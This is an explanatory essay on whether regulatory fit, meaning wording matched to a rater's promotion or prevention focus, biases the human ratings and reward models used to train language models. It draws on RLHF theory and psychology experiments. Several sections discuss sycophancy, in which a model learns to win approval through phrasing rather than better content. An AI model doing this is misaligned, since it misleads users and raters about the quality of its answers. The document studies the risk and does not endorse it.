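# Regulatory fit as a bias in human ratings of language model outputs

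## Regulatory fit and the human ratings that train language models

Regulatory fit is a term from the psychology of motivation for the state of a person who pursues a goal in a way that suits the kind of concern behind it. Persuasion researchers have reported that people tend to respond better to messages whose wording suits them in this sense. Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on the scores that people give to the models' answers. If wording that suits the raters earns an answer a higher score than its content deserves, the training could teach a model to win approval by phrasing. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly on ratings of model outputs, so the evidence for now comes from neighbouring fields.

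Suppose someone asks a model whether it is worth backing up the files on a laptop. One answer runs:

> Yes. Copy your files to an external drive every week and keep a second copy online. When a laptop fails, a backup lets you carry on with all your photos and documents, and you can be working on a new machine within an hour.

Another runs:

> Yes. Copy your files to an external drive every week and keep a second copy online. When a laptop fails, a backup saves you from losing any of your photos and documents, and moving to a new machine won't hold you up for more than an hour.

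Both answers recommend the same copies on the same schedule, and both promise the same files after the same hour. The first has eager framing: wording that presents a course of action as a way to secure gains or not miss them. The second has vigilant framing, which presents the same course of action as a way to avoid losses or mistakes. (A backup is a precaution by nature, so eager wording comes a little less easily here than it would for, say, learning a language.)

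### Regulatory focus and regulatory fit

The two framings go back to a theory of motivation by the Columbia University psychologist E. Tory Higgins. In *Beyond Pleasure and Pain* (1997), Higgins accepted that people approach pleasure and avoid pain, but argued that this principle doesn't explain how they do it. To explain this, he proposed regulatory focus, a person's orientation in pursuing a goal. People with a promotion focus are concerned with hopes, advancement, and gains won or missed, while people with a prevention focus are concerned with duties, safety, and losses avoided or suffered.

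Each focus has its own pleasures and pains, so the distinction isn't the same as that between optimists and pessimists. Higgins illustrates this with parenting. Hugging a child for behaving well, or taking away a toy the child won't share, teaches the child to watch for whether good things happen. Childproofing the house, or shouting when the child doesn't listen, teaches the child to watch for bad things.

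Upbringing of this sort can leave a person with a chronic focus, a lasting tendency toward promotion or prevention. A task, an instruction or a situation can also induce a focus temporarily. In a 1994 experiment that Higgins describes, he and his colleagues asked undergraduates to report how either their hopes or their sense of duty had changed over time, and then had them read episodes from another student's life. Those who had written about hopes were better at remembering episodes in which the student pursued something directly, such as getting up early to be on time for a good class. Those who had written about duties were better at remembering episodes in which the student avoided an obstacle, such as not registering for a Spanish class that clashed with photography. Higgins adds that task instructions can induce a focus if they spell out which actions bring gains or losses. Paid raters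 work from instructions, so a guideline that emphasizes penalties for mistakes might well put a rater into a prevention focus whatever their temperament, though that is an inference from the theory and not a finding.

Regulatory fit occurs when a person's way of pursuing a goal suits their focus. *Transfer of Value From Fit* (Higgins, Idson and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of students on the same course who all want an A. One student may see the A as an accomplishment and another may see it as a responsibility. Students can pursue the grade eagerly, by reading beyond the assigned texts, or vigilantly, by taking care to fulfil every course requirement. The eager strategy suits the first student and the vigilant strategy suits the second. The A is worth having either way, but a student whose strategy suits their focus also feels right about what they are doing.

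Regulatory fit occurs when the way a person pursues a goal suits their regulatory focus, so eagerness fits a promotion focus and vigilance fits a prevention focus. Higgins and colleagues also described the two strategies in terms of signal detection. An eager strategy seeks hits and tries to avoid misses, while a vigilant strategy seeks correct rejections and tries to avoid false alarms. A later summary of the theory, *Value From Regulatory Fit* (2005), describes fit as changing how strongly people experience value, "how good or how bad one feels about something". A bad answer worded to suit a rater's focus might therefore feel worse rather than better.

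The students in the example are doing something, whereas a rater only reads. Framing fit extends the idea to reading, as regulatory fit between the wording of a response and the focus of the person rating it. For a rater in a promotion focus, the eager backup answer is the matched response and the vigilant one is the mismatched response. For a rater in a prevention focus, the two are reversed. Psychologists have several theories of why a match should raise a rating, and most are versions of the idea that the reader attributes to the message a feeling that came from the fit.

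### Effects that resemble framing fit

People may all respond more to the same kind of wording. *Distinguishing Gains from Nonlosses and Losses from Nongains* (2000) cites research in which losses generally affect people more than gains of the same size, so the vigilant backup answer might make a stronger impression on everyone. Framing fit, by contrast, requires the direction of the preference to change with the rater's focus.

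Framing fit is also different from agreement. A rater who thinks online storage is a racket will dislike both backup answers, because both recommend an online copy. A model that dropped the online copy to please this rater would be changing its advice, which is the familiar form of flattery, whereas framing fit leaves the advice the same.

Topical relevance is the hardest effect to separate from regulatory fit. Higgins and colleagues distinguish the value of fit from the value of pursuing a goal that matters to the person, and the same distinction applies to model responses. If the vigilant answer had also mentioned ransomware, a rater in a prevention focus might have scored it higher because they wanted to know about ransomware. That would be a sound preference for content rather than an effect of fit. Anyone who writes eager and vigilant versions of a text carelessly will mention different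 facts in each. The backup pair avoids this only because every claim in one answer has a counterpart in the other.

### From ratings to a trained model

The training method at issue is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe its standard form in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. People compare pairs of responses and indicate which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then tune the language model to produce responses that the second model predicts people will prefer.

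Developers train language models on preference labels, which record a rater's choice between two responses or score for a single response. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes how developers collect these labels. Raters comparing two responses to a prompt often use a graded scale. A five-point scale allows a tie, but the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work on its Claude models does not. Ordinary users also supply labels when they press a thumbs-up button or pick between two answers in a chat product, but the datasets behind the most popular models come from professional workforces, often hired through specialist vendors. Developers also use labels generated by other models, in proportions they do not disclose.

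Before training, developers commonly reduce a graded rating to a binary label, chosen or rejected. Lambert points out that the chosen response need only be better than the alternative, not correct, and that the two may be very close in content. If framing fit exists, these practices would increase its effect on the data. A rater who compares the backup pair on the eight-point scale has to favour one response even though both give the same advice, and the binary label then gives a slight preference the same weight as a strong one.

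Ghafouri and colleagues give a reason to think such leanings are common. Drawing on decades of survey and decision research, they argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from whatever cues are salient, especially on ambiguous or value-laden questions. They include surface wording among the influences that can sway a label but that a model should not learn. They also acknowledge that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better. If they are right, framing fit should have hardly any effect in those cases and matter most when the responses are close in quality.

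The second model in the process is the reward model, which developers train on preference labels to predict which response people will prefer. The usual starting point is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls it the backbone of reward modelling. For two responses $A$ and $B$ to a prompt $x$, it amounts to

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

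The left-hand side is the probability that a rater who sees both responses chooses $A$. The reward $r$ is a single number for each response, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change it. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%.

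Fitting the reward model means adjusting $r$ to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and cautions that the reward represents whatever aspects of a response the raters were using. If wording influenced their choices, part of the reward is for wording.

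The language model then writes responses to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation makes high-scoring responses more likely. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels, under the same Bradley–Terry assumption. Lambert objects that both methods combine helpfulness, honesty, tone and length into one number, along with the annotator's psychology and how the comparison was presented, and that developers then optimise hard for that number.

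The main concern here is sycophancy, a model's tendency to please people at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. Lambert defines it more narrowly, as excessive agreement with a user's stated beliefs and flattery at the expense of truthfulness, and he counts it among the biases that models pick up from preference data. A model that gives an anxious user the vigilant backup answer is not yet sycophantic, because the advice is the same and a good teacher adjusts their phrasing too. It becomes a problem if raters choose answers with well-fitted wording over better answers, because training on those labels rewards phrasing over substance.

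### The question, and why ordinary feedback data cannot settle it

With content held constant, does the score that a response receives depend on the interaction of the rater's focus and the response's framing? "Interaction" has its statistical meaning: the effect of one thing varies with the level of another. Write $s(f,w)$ for the average score that raters with focus $f$ give to a response with wording $w$. The quantity of interest is

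$$\Delta = \big[s(\text{promotion},\text{eager}) - s(\text{promotion},\text{vigilant})\big] - \big[s(\text{prevention},\text{eager}) - s(\text{prevention},\text{vigilant})\big]$$

Framing fit predicts that $\Delta > 0$. A preference for vigilant wording that all raters share lowers both brackets by the same amount, so it cancels out. A tendency among prevention-focused raters to rate everything lower also cancels out.

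Suppose that, on a seven-point scale, promotion-focused raters give the eager backup answer 5.4 and the vigilant one 5.0, while prevention-focused raters give the reverse scores. Then $\Delta$ is 0.8, a sizeable effect. But if the two groups are the same size, each answer averages 5.2, and an analyst who does not know the raters' focus will conclude that the wording made no difference. If most raters are promotion-focused, the eager answer has the higher average, and the same analyst will report a general preference for upbeat prose.

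A reward model is in much the same position as that analyst. In the Bradley–Terry formula above, $r$ depends on the prompt and the response, with no term for the person judging. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, including the identity of the rater. Their example is an assistant for college applicants whose customers come mostly from high-income families. Most raters have no use for information about the Pell Grant, an American aid scheme for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to say less about it, which hurts the students who need it. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that standard fitting ranks responses by what voting theorists call the Borda count, the average probability that a response beats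 the alternatives, taken over all raters together. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a correction for raters who use scoring scales differently, also criticises the standard procedure for dropping the index that identifies the annotator and so confusing differences between raters with differences in reward.

Existing datasets are of little help in detecting this bias. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), an analysis of disagreement between groups of annotators, the widely used dataset HelpSteer2 provides aggregated scores without annotator identities, and few datasets keep each annotator's labels. MultiPref does keep them, for 10,461 comparisons that were each labeled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. But knowing who gave a label doesn't reveal that person's regulatory focus. An analyst can't simply infer the focus from pairwise choices either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026)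 cites a proof that such choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses. Induced focus makes the inference harder, since the same person may rate in a promotion focus one day and a prevention focus the next. Even a pattern that matched annotators' focus could have another source. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" means informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Similarly, a cautious rater may have a cautious idea of help.

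A reward model may still pick up a rater's focus from the prompt. When raters write their own prompts, a line like "I'm terrified of losing my thesis" hints at their state of mind. The reward model could then learn that vigilant answers get high ratings after such prompts, even though nobody recorded the rater's focus. Lambert mentions a related open question, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses, given the risk of sycophancy.

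## Persuasion experiments on matched and mismatched wording

Feedback datasets don't record the rater's focus, but persuasion researchers have been recording it for more than twenty years. They usually measure or induce each reader's focus, give the reader an eager or a vigilant version of a text, and ask for ratings. This design is enough to estimate $\Delta$, but only for persuasive texts.

### One article and two kinds of reader

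The experiment most similar to a rater scoring a response is Study 2 of *Regulatory Fit and Persuasion*, by Cesario, Grant and Higgins (2004). The researchers used a questionnaire to find out whether each of 86 students had a chronic promotion or prevention focus. Each student then read an article in favour of a new education policy and rated how persuasive it was. The article had an eager version and a vigilant version, which differed in the wording of 16 sentences. For example, the eager version referred to more children succeeding, and the vigilant version to fewer children failing.

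| Reader's chronic focus | Eager version | Vigilant version |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 4.66 | 4.18 |
| Prevention | 4.35 | 4.86 |

Each group found the matched version more persuasive, by 0.48 points among promotion-focused students and 0.51 among prevention-focused students, so $\Delta$ is 0.99. If the groups were the same size, both versions averaged about 4.5 across all readers, so the overall averages don't show the effect, as in the invented backup example.

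The interaction was statistically significant, but neither of the two differences within a group was. This can happen because $\Delta$ adds the two differences, which roughly doubles the effect, while the standard error grows only by a factor of about 1.4. The groups were also small, so even if matched wording raised ratings by half a standard deviation, the difference within a given group would be significant only about a third of the time in a study of this size.

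The same test results allow a rough estimate of the standardised differences (the differences divided by the standard deviation of the ratings). Suppose the four groups had about 21 students each and the same standard deviation $s$. The standard error of a difference within a group is then about $0.31s$, and that of $\Delta$ is about $0.43s$. Significance at the usual 5% level requires an effect about twice its standard error, so $s$ must be below about 1.15 for $\Delta$ to be significant and above about 0.84 for the larger of the two differences not to be. Matched wording therefore raised ratings by between 0.4 and 0.6 standard deviations in each group. Psychologists would call that a medium-sized effect, and it could change many rankings in a set of responses of similar quality.

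Even with a larger sample, this design could not show that students' focus caused their preference, because the researchers could assign the versions but not the focus. Cautious students may differ from ambitious ones in their politics or upbringing, and one of those differences might explain why they liked the vigilant version.

Inducing the focus avoids that problem, and Cesario and colleagues did so in Study 1, in which 106 students read a message about eating fruit and vegetables. Matched wording again did better. But the content of the message differed between the promotion and prevention conditions, a flaw that the researchers acknowledge. A reader who hears about the benefits of vegetables for energy and a reader who hears about their benefits for immunity have different reasons to eat them, and one reason may simply sound better in eager wording. Study 2 is the better guide for this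 reason, because everyone read about the same policy. (Studies 3 and 4 are mainly about why fit has an effect.)

### Matching the frame to the topic

Lee and Aaker's *Bringing the Frame Into Focus* (2004) is often cited alongside Cesario and colleagues as evidence that matched messages persuade, but the two papers concern different kinds of match. Lee and Aaker's first experiment advertised grape juice either as a source of energy or as a way to protect the arteries, and framed each appeal as either a gain or a loss. The energy advertisement had a line about either getting energized or not missing out on getting energized. The artery advertisement had a line about either preventing clogged arteries or not missing out on preventing them.

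The gain frame worked better when the message was about energy, and the loss frame worked better when it was about arteries. Lee and Aaker found the same pattern when they manipulated how much risk readers perceived, which they treated as another way to induce vigilance. In these first three experiments, the frame is matched to the message's topic or the risk attached to it, so we can tell which advertisement is matched without knowing the reader's lasting focus.

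The frames also differ from those of Cesario and colleagues. Eager framing, as defined earlier, covers both securing a gain and not missing it, so both versions of the energy line are eager. Both versions of the arteries line are vigilant. Lee and Aaker varied whether the line mentioned what the reader would get by drinking the juice or what they would forgo by not drinking it.

Study 2 of Cesario and colleagues is therefore the relevant design for testing whether raters with different orientations favour different wordings. Lee and Aaker's results would matter to feedback data in another way. If raters in general prefer loss-framed answers to questions about hazards, a reward model could learn that preference without any information about the raters, because the text contains both the topic and the frame. That would be a bias in wording, but not framing fit in the sense used here.

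### Political messages

Raters mostly judge answers on subjects they already have some opinion about, so experiments on contested political issues are a useful check. Mannetti, Brizi and colleagues (2013), in *Framing Political Messages to Fit the Audience's Regulatory Orientation*, ran two such experiments with students in Rome. They flashed words on a screen for 15 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to report seeing them. Words such as "desire" and "gain" were meant to induce a promotion focus, and words such as "duties" and "responsibilities" a prevention focus. In a word-completion task afterwards, students produced more words related to the focus they had been given, which suggests the method worked.

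In the first experiment, 74 students read a politician's case for nuclear power. One version said that nuclear power "increases the independence" of the economy from oil, and the other said that it "reduces the dependence" on oil. This is about as close as these studies come to changing only the wording. The researchers then measured attitudes with a reaction-time test of how readily students associated pictures of nuclear energy with pleasant or unpleasant words, and with rating scales for how useful, economical and safe nuclear power is. Fit affected the reaction times, mainly among students in a promotion focus, but had no detectable effect on the ratings. Mannetti and colleagues suggest that the ratings didn't move because Italian opinion on nuclear power was too firmly set and because the message contained little about safety. Preference labels are also explicit ratings, so this experiment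 counts against an effect on them.

The second experiment used only explicit ratings. Sixty students read a candidate's answer on immigration, which proposed accepting 20% of applicants or, in the vigilant version, rejecting only 80%. Fit affected three of the six outcomes: the students' overall evaluation of the candidate, their intention to vote for the candidate, and how much good they expected the candidate's election to do. It did not affect how energetic or honest the candidate seemed, or the perceived validity of the arguments. Perceived validity is the outcome most like a judgement of an answer's quality.

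The effects that did appear are suspiciously large. On a ten-point scale, students in a promotion focus gave the candidate 6.47 after the eager version and 4.33 after the vigilant one, a gap of about 1.8 standard deviations. This is three or four times as large as the differences in Cesario and colleagues' Study 2. With about 15 students in each group, such estimates are very unstable. The researchers had looked at six outcomes, and the three interaction tests only just reached significance, with $F$ values between 4.3 and 4.7 where about 4.0 was needed. In the prevention groups, none of the differences between versions was significant.

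A simpler problem was that the vigilant version used double negatives. In English translation, its candidate wants "to avoid not having" enough immigrants and promises to "make sure not to hinder" agreements with other countries. The eager version makes the same points without the double negatives. Students in both groups rated the eager version's arguments as more valid (3.87 against 2.83) and its author as more honest. These effects were stronger than any effect of fit. They cancel out of $\Delta$ because both groups shared the preference, but they show how easily an attempt to change only the framing can change how well a text reads.

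Luttig and Lavine (2015), in *Politicians' ability to persuade citizens about policies depends on people's values*, describe a survey experiment with eight policy issues. They measured respondents' regulatory focus with six statements, including one about being more oriented toward preventing losses than achieving gains, and then presented each policy in a gain or a loss frame. For instance, they described a tax cut for large businesses as either promoting hiring or preventing firing. The loss frame raised support among people with a strong prevention focus, and the gain frame raised it among people with a strong promotion focus.

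Luttig and Lavine treat the two frames as equivalent, but hiring and firing are different events. A voter could reasonably support a tax cut that saves existing jobs and oppose one that creates new ones, or the reverse. Some of the apparent fit may be a preference for content, as in the ransomware example.

Their other main finding is that the effect was largely confined to less educated respondents. Better-educated respondents relied mostly on their ideology. Highly educated raters may still be affected, because the explanation Luttig and Lavine give wouldn't carry over to most prompts. Strong political views can help someone judge a tax cut, but not two answers about backing up a laptop.

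### Paid readers outside the university

The participants in *Effects of nature values and regulatory fit of message framing* (Woltin, Sneddon and Bardi, 2022) are the most like paid raters. The researchers recruited Australian adults through a commercial online panel and paid each A$1.30. The final sample of 557 had an average age of about 52. The researchers had measured regulatory focus ten months earlier in a survey of nearly 2,000 people. They invited back only those who scored in the upper half for one focus and the lower half for the other, which should have made an effect of fit easier to find.

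Participants read an article on climate change, supposedly by a journalism student, that emphasised either helping nature flourish or preventing its destruction. They rated how convincing, effective and compelling it was, how much they liked it, their general impression of it, and how "right" it felt. Woltin and colleagues took or adapted these questions from Cesario and colleagues, so the two studies are unusually easy to compare.

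The sample as a whole showed no sign of fit. The paper's regression results allow a rough estimate of $\Delta$ for two readers with opposite profiles. One is a standard deviation above average in promotion focus and a standard deviation below average in prevention focus, and the other is the reverse. If both care about nature to an average degree, $\Delta$ is about 0.07 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.05 standard deviations. The uncertainty is considerable, but the upper end of the 95% interval is only a little above half a standard deviation. The corresponding figure for Cesario and colleagues' Study 2 is 0.9 to 1.2 standard deviations.

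The effect did appear among participants who placed a high priority on nature. The stronger their promotion focus, the more highly they rated the eager article. The same calculation gives a $\Delta$ of almost 0.9 points for this group. Among participants who placed a low priority on nature, the estimate is about as large in the opposite direction, though the relevant interaction was not significant. Woltin and colleagues had predicted that fit would matter more to people who cared about the subject, and they used a stricter significance threshold because they were testing two such interactions. This makes the result more credible than a subgroup found by searching. But the two key tests in the high-priority group were close to the conventional 0.05 threshold, with $p$-values of 0.035 and 0.048.

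Prevention focus did not detectably change the effect of the framing. Among the possible reasons Woltin and colleagues offer is that the vigilant article contained more negations and may have seemed less direct. Mannetti and colleagues' vigilant message had the same weakness, so it's hard to tell whether prevention-focused readers are less susceptible or whether researchers find it harder to write well for them. Woltin and Sneddon (2025), in *Examining Personal Values and Regulatory Fit in Poverty Alleviation Appeals*, found the same one-sided pattern with appeals about poverty.

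Participants could also give A$0.80 of their payment to charity. Caring about nature strongly predicted whether they gave to an environmental charity, but fit didn't. Woltin and colleagues conclude that research on donations needs to study what people do, because their evaluations may not predict it. This doesn't help people collecting feedback for a model, because training uses the ratings and includes no data on what the raters would have done.

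Other recent evidence is more favourable to regulatory fit. In both experiments in *Promoting physical activity* (2025), people rated information about exercise more highly when its framing matched their regulatory focus, whether that focus was chronic or induced. Exercise advice is also closer than a speech on immigration to what people ask chatbots for.

### What changes when the reader is a rater

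All the experiments that measured or induced a reader's focus compared people who had read different versions. A rater producing a preference label often sees two responses side by side. This could weaken the effect, since a rater who sees both backup answers can tell that the advice is the same and may decide that the wording shouldn't count. It could also strengthen the effect, because the wording may be the only difference left to choose by.

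Some of the variation in the persuasion studies comes from people who give high or low scores to everything. Side-by-side comparison removes that variation because the same person judges both texts, so a shift of half a point could decide more comparisons than the standardised differences suggest. Cesario and colleagues' result doesn't convert directly into a percentage of changed labels.

Raters also answer different questions from participants in persuasion experiments. Persuasion researchers ask whether a message is convincing, or whether the reader now supports the policy. Raters are supposed to judge whether an answer is correct and useful, often with written guidelines, and they can sometimes check. For example, a rater can look up whether an external drive is a sensible place for a backup, whereas a student can't look up whether an education policy will succeed. The second experiment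 by Mannetti and colleagues gives some reason to expect a smaller effect on judgements of quality, since fit changed what students thought of the candidate but not what they thought of the arguments. But in Woltin and colleagues' data, participants' ratings of persuasiveness and liking had a correlation of 0.89, so people asked to judge quality may largely be reporting whether they enjoyed the text.

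Most of these experiments used students, who read one text on a subject chosen because it mattered to them. Paid raters judge many responses to questions that other people asked. If fit depends on caring about the subject, as it seemed to among the Australian participants, it may have little effect on a rater making their fortieth comparison of the day. But an ordinary user who asks a chatbot about their own laptop, reads one answer and presses the thumbs-up button is in much the same position as the reader of a persuasive message.

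## Experiments on why matched wording is rated higher

Matched wording may or may not affect paid raters as it does readers of persuasive messages, depending on why the match has an effect. Psychologists have offered three main explanations. These lead to the same prediction for good answers but different predictions for bad ones, and raters see many of both.

### Three explanations

On the misattribution account, when a rater in a prevention focus reads the vigilant backup answer, wording that suits their concerns gives them a mild feeling of rightness. Because they have this feeling while judging the answer, they take it for a reaction to the answer. If this account is right, a matched answer should get a higher rating whatever its quality, and the increase should disappear once the rater realises where the feeling came from.

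On the fluency account, people rate matched text higher because it is easier to read and they tend to mistake ease for quality. Someone already thinking about what could go wrong, for example, finds a sentence about lost photos easy to follow. This account also suggests that the match should matter little when both answers are so short and plain that they are easy to read anyway, as with the backup answers. The two accounts overlap, since ease may be part of what makes an answer feel right, as Lee and Aaker, who ran the grape juice experiments, suggested.

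On the engagement account, fit makes raters more absorbed in the task, so they react more strongly to the answer. Matched wording should therefore raise the score of an answer they like and lower the score of one they dislike.

Suppose a rater would normally give a good answer 5.5 and a poor one 2.5 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. If fit adds 0.4 to every rating, the scores become 5.9 and 2.9. If fit instead increases each rating's distance from neutral by 25%, they become 5.9 and 2.1. Researchers can't distinguish these two effects if they test only good answers.

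### The price of a mug

The best-known evidence for misattribution comes from experiments in which Higgins and colleagues asked students to price a coffee mug. They first measured each student's chronic focus by how quickly the student could describe the person they hoped to be and the person they felt they ought to be. They then offered each student a Columbia University mug or a cheap disposable pen as a gift. Half the students were asked to think about what they would gain by choosing each object, and the other half about what they would lose by not choosing it. Nearly everyone chose the mug, as the researchers had intended.

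In Study 1, 85 students took part, and those who chose the mug then estimated its price. In Study 2, 122 students could buy the mug with their own money, including $5 they had just earned. The price was sealed in an envelope, and students got the mug if their offer was high enough. They paid what they had offered, which gave every group the same reason to bid low. Study 3 repeated the design of Study 1 with 42 students.

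| Chronic focus and way of choosing | Study 1, estimated price | Study 2, price offered | Study 3, estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion, eager | $8.78 | $4.76 | $6.94 |
| Promotion, vigilant | $6.32 | $3.11 | $4.61 |
| Prevention, eager | $5.00 | $2.49 | $5.20 |
| Prevention, vigilant | $8.07 | $4.68 | $6.86 |

Students whose way of choosing suited their focus valued the mug about 50% more in Study 1, almost 70% more in Study 2 and 40% more in Study 3. The effect on an ordinary student is smaller, because these averages come only from the third of the sample that leaned most towards promotion and the third that leaned most towards prevention. But the significance tests used the whole sample, and in all three studies they supported a fit effect for both promotion and prevention focus.

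It is less clear whether fit raised the price or mismatch lowered it. Higgins and colleagues pooled the three studies and concluded that both happened. Their evidence was that after an eager choice, the price rose with the strength of a student's promotion focus and fell with the strength of their prevention focus, while after a vigilant choice the pattern reversed. But every group chose with a prescribed strategy, so there is no neutral price to compare with.

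The students were choosing rather than reading, which limits the comparison with ratings. Differences in content might explain the results of the persuasion experiments, but they can't explain the prices here, because the mug was the same however a student had thought about it.

### Mood, ease and effectiveness

In Study 3, good mood did not explain the effect of fit on price. The students rated their mood on eight items. Fit did not improve their mood, and it still affected price after the researchers adjusted for mood. The study also tested an explanation from dissonance theory, which holds that people justify a free choice by valuing what they chose more and what they rejected less. If fit had only made the choice feel freer, it should have lowered the value of the rejected pen, but it raised the pen's estimated price by 24%.

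In Study 5, the researchers asked 198 students to suggest improvements to middle school, either by adding good things (the eager task) or by eliminating bad ones (the vigilant task). The students then rated how much those years influence a person's later development. Fit raised these ratings, but it was unrelated to how easy the students had found the task or how effective they thought their approach would be. The effect came mostly from prevention-focused students, whose ratings averaged 7.53 on a nine-point scale after the vigilant task and 6.92 after the eager one. Promotion-focused students averaged 6.99 after the vigilant task and 7.06 after the eager one.

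Forty-two people are too few to show that fit has no effect on mood, although Higgins and colleagues also cite an unpublished replication by Spiegel and Higgins that measured mood, ease and effectiveness and found the same pattern. Study 5 measured how easy it was to think up suggestions. This has little bearing on whether matched text is easier to read, so the result doesn't rule out the fluency account.

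In Study 4, the feeling of fit carried over to an unrelated judgment. Ninety-two undergraduates wrote about a hope or a duty and listed either eager or vigilant plans for it. Then, in what they believed was a separate task, they rated how good-natured three dogs looked in photographs. On a five-point scale, the two groups whose plans suited their goal averaged 3.50 and 3.71, while the other two averaged 3.10 and 3.28.

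If the feeling spreads this easily, some fit will not distort preference labels. A cautious rater who works from guidelines about avoiding mistakes may feel right throughout a session and score every answer a little higher, which leaves the rankings unchanged. The pen result suggests that when answers are shown side by side, the feeling one answer produces may also raise the other's score. Study 3 found no difference between fit's effects on the mug and on the pen, but it was too small to rule out a difference.

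### Asking people how right they feel

If people mistake a feeling for a judgement, pointing out the feeling should reduce the mistake. Spiegel and Higgins tested this with the mug. After the students had chosen, the experimenters told them that a strategy can sometimes make people "feel right" and asked them to rate how right they felt. When the students then estimated the mug's price, fit no longer affected their estimates.

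Cesario, Grant and Higgins used the same idea in Study 3 of *Regulatory Fit and Persuasion*. Unlike in their first two studies, the fit came from a separate task before the message. Participants thought about a hope or a duty and about eager or vigilant ways to pursue it, and then everyone read the same neutrally worded message in favour of a proposal. Those who had experienced fit viewed the proposal more favourably, with an average rating of 5.56 against 4.96 for those who had not. Their ratings of the message itself were not significantly higher.

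Raters score the response, so the second result is more relevant. Mannetti and colleagues found a similar difference between ratings of the candidate and ratings of the arguments. In Cesario and colleagues' Study 2, fit raised ratings of an article's persuasiveness, but there the article's wording created the fit. Perhaps the feeling of fit affects ratings of the message only when the message produces it, though one non-significant result is weak evidence for this.

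When the researchers asked participants beforehand how right they felt, fit no longer affected their opinions. Participants who had experienced fit were also less confident in their opinions than those who had not, whereas they were more confident when the question was left out. This reversal looks more like overcorrection than simple subtraction of the misplaced feeling, which should have eliminated the difference. People who suspected their feelings had come from elsewhere may have begun to distrust their opinions as well.

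The question may also have made people think harder, which could weaken many kinds of bias. The result is therefore good evidence that a feeling is involved, but weaker evidence of how that feeling affects ratings. In particular, it doesn't show whether fit raises every score or makes positive reactions more positive and negative reactions more negative.

In Study 4, Cesario and colleagues also examined participants' thoughts about the message. Fit made the message more persuasive among people with positive thoughts and lowered the ratings among those with negative thoughts. Cesario and colleagues concluded that fit makes the reader's own evaluation feel right, whether it is positive or negative. This differs substantially from the original idea that people transfer a pleasant feeling to the object, and the misattribution account then predicts much the same results as the engagement account.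 Participants supplied the thoughts themselves, however, so those with negative thoughts may have differed from the others in more than their reaction to the message.

### Easier reading, or more careful reading

Lee and Aaker tested fluency in the last three experiments of *Bringing the Frame Into Focus*. In Experiment 4A, participants reported that an advertisement was easier to process when its frame suited its topic. Experiment 4B used a perceptual test instead of self-report, and participants were better at identifying briefly displayed words after a matching advertisement. In Experiment 5, participants could think of more reasons to support a matching message. Greater ease was associated with more favorable opinions in these experiments, as the fluency account requires.

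However, the match was again between the frame and the topic. A line about missing out on energy is slightly awkward English and would probably slow down any reader, ambitious or cautious. These experiments show that a coherent advertisement is easier to take in and more persuasive than a less coherent one. They don't show whether a given answer is easier for one rater than for another.

An eye-tracking experiment comes closer to explaining why matched wording is rated higher. In *Eye-tracking evidence shows that non-fit messaging impacts attention, attitudes and choice*, Fridman, Ubel and Higgins (2018) had 196 students write about three occasions when they had either achieved gains or avoided losses, to induce a focus on one or the other. The students then read a page on the pros and cons of vaccination, worded in terms of either gains or losses, while a camera recorded their eye movements.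 A second page, the same for everyone, described a fictitious vaccine whose risks outweighed its benefits. The vaccine carried a 9% risk of a severe allergic reaction that was worse than the disease, and an unvaccinated traveller had only a 1% chance of catching the disease.

Students who read the mismatched version of the first page rested their eyes on each spot for an average of 0.22 seconds, against 0.21 for the matched version. The difference is small, but it was statistically significant for the list of pros ($p = 0.002$). Total reading time was also longer, at 101 seconds against 89, but this difference was not significant. Most of the students favoured vaccination at the start. Both groups became less favourable after reading, and the mismatched group changed more.

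Fridman and colleagues interpret the longer fixations as more thorough reading. But they also cite research showing that people's eyes rest longer on rare and misspelled words, so the mismatched page may have been harder to read, as the fluency account would predict. The data can't show whether readers chose to make more effort or needed to because the text was harder.

If mismatched readers were more careful, they benefited little from it. Sixty per cent of all the students chose to take the harmful vaccine, and the framing had no direct effect on their choice or on how well they recalled the risks. There were indirect effects, in which mismatch weakened attitudes and weaker attitudes went with better choices and recall. But the experiment assigned only the framing, and students who changed their minds may have been more attentive anyway. The matched and mismatched groups also did not differ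 in how convincing they found the information, which is the measure in this study closest to rating an answer.

### Engagement and its critics

Higgins, in *Value From Hedonic Experience and Engagement* (2006), treats value as a force of attraction or repulsion whose strength depends partly on how pleasant or unpleasant the thing is and partly on how engaged the person is. Higgins and Scholer, in *Engaging the Consumer* (2009), describe engagement as absorption or sustained attention. Their laboratory's measures of engagement included how long people persisted with a task and how hard they pressed with an arm while doing it.

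The theory covers much more than fit. In one experiment that Higgins and Scholer describe, participants solved anagrams to win a prize while an unpleasant sound played. The researchers presented the sound to some participants as interference to oppose and to others as a nuisance to cope with. Participants who found the noise more difficult valued the prize more if they were opposing the noise and less if they were coping with it. The explanation is that opposing a noise draws people into the task, while coping with it draws their attention away.

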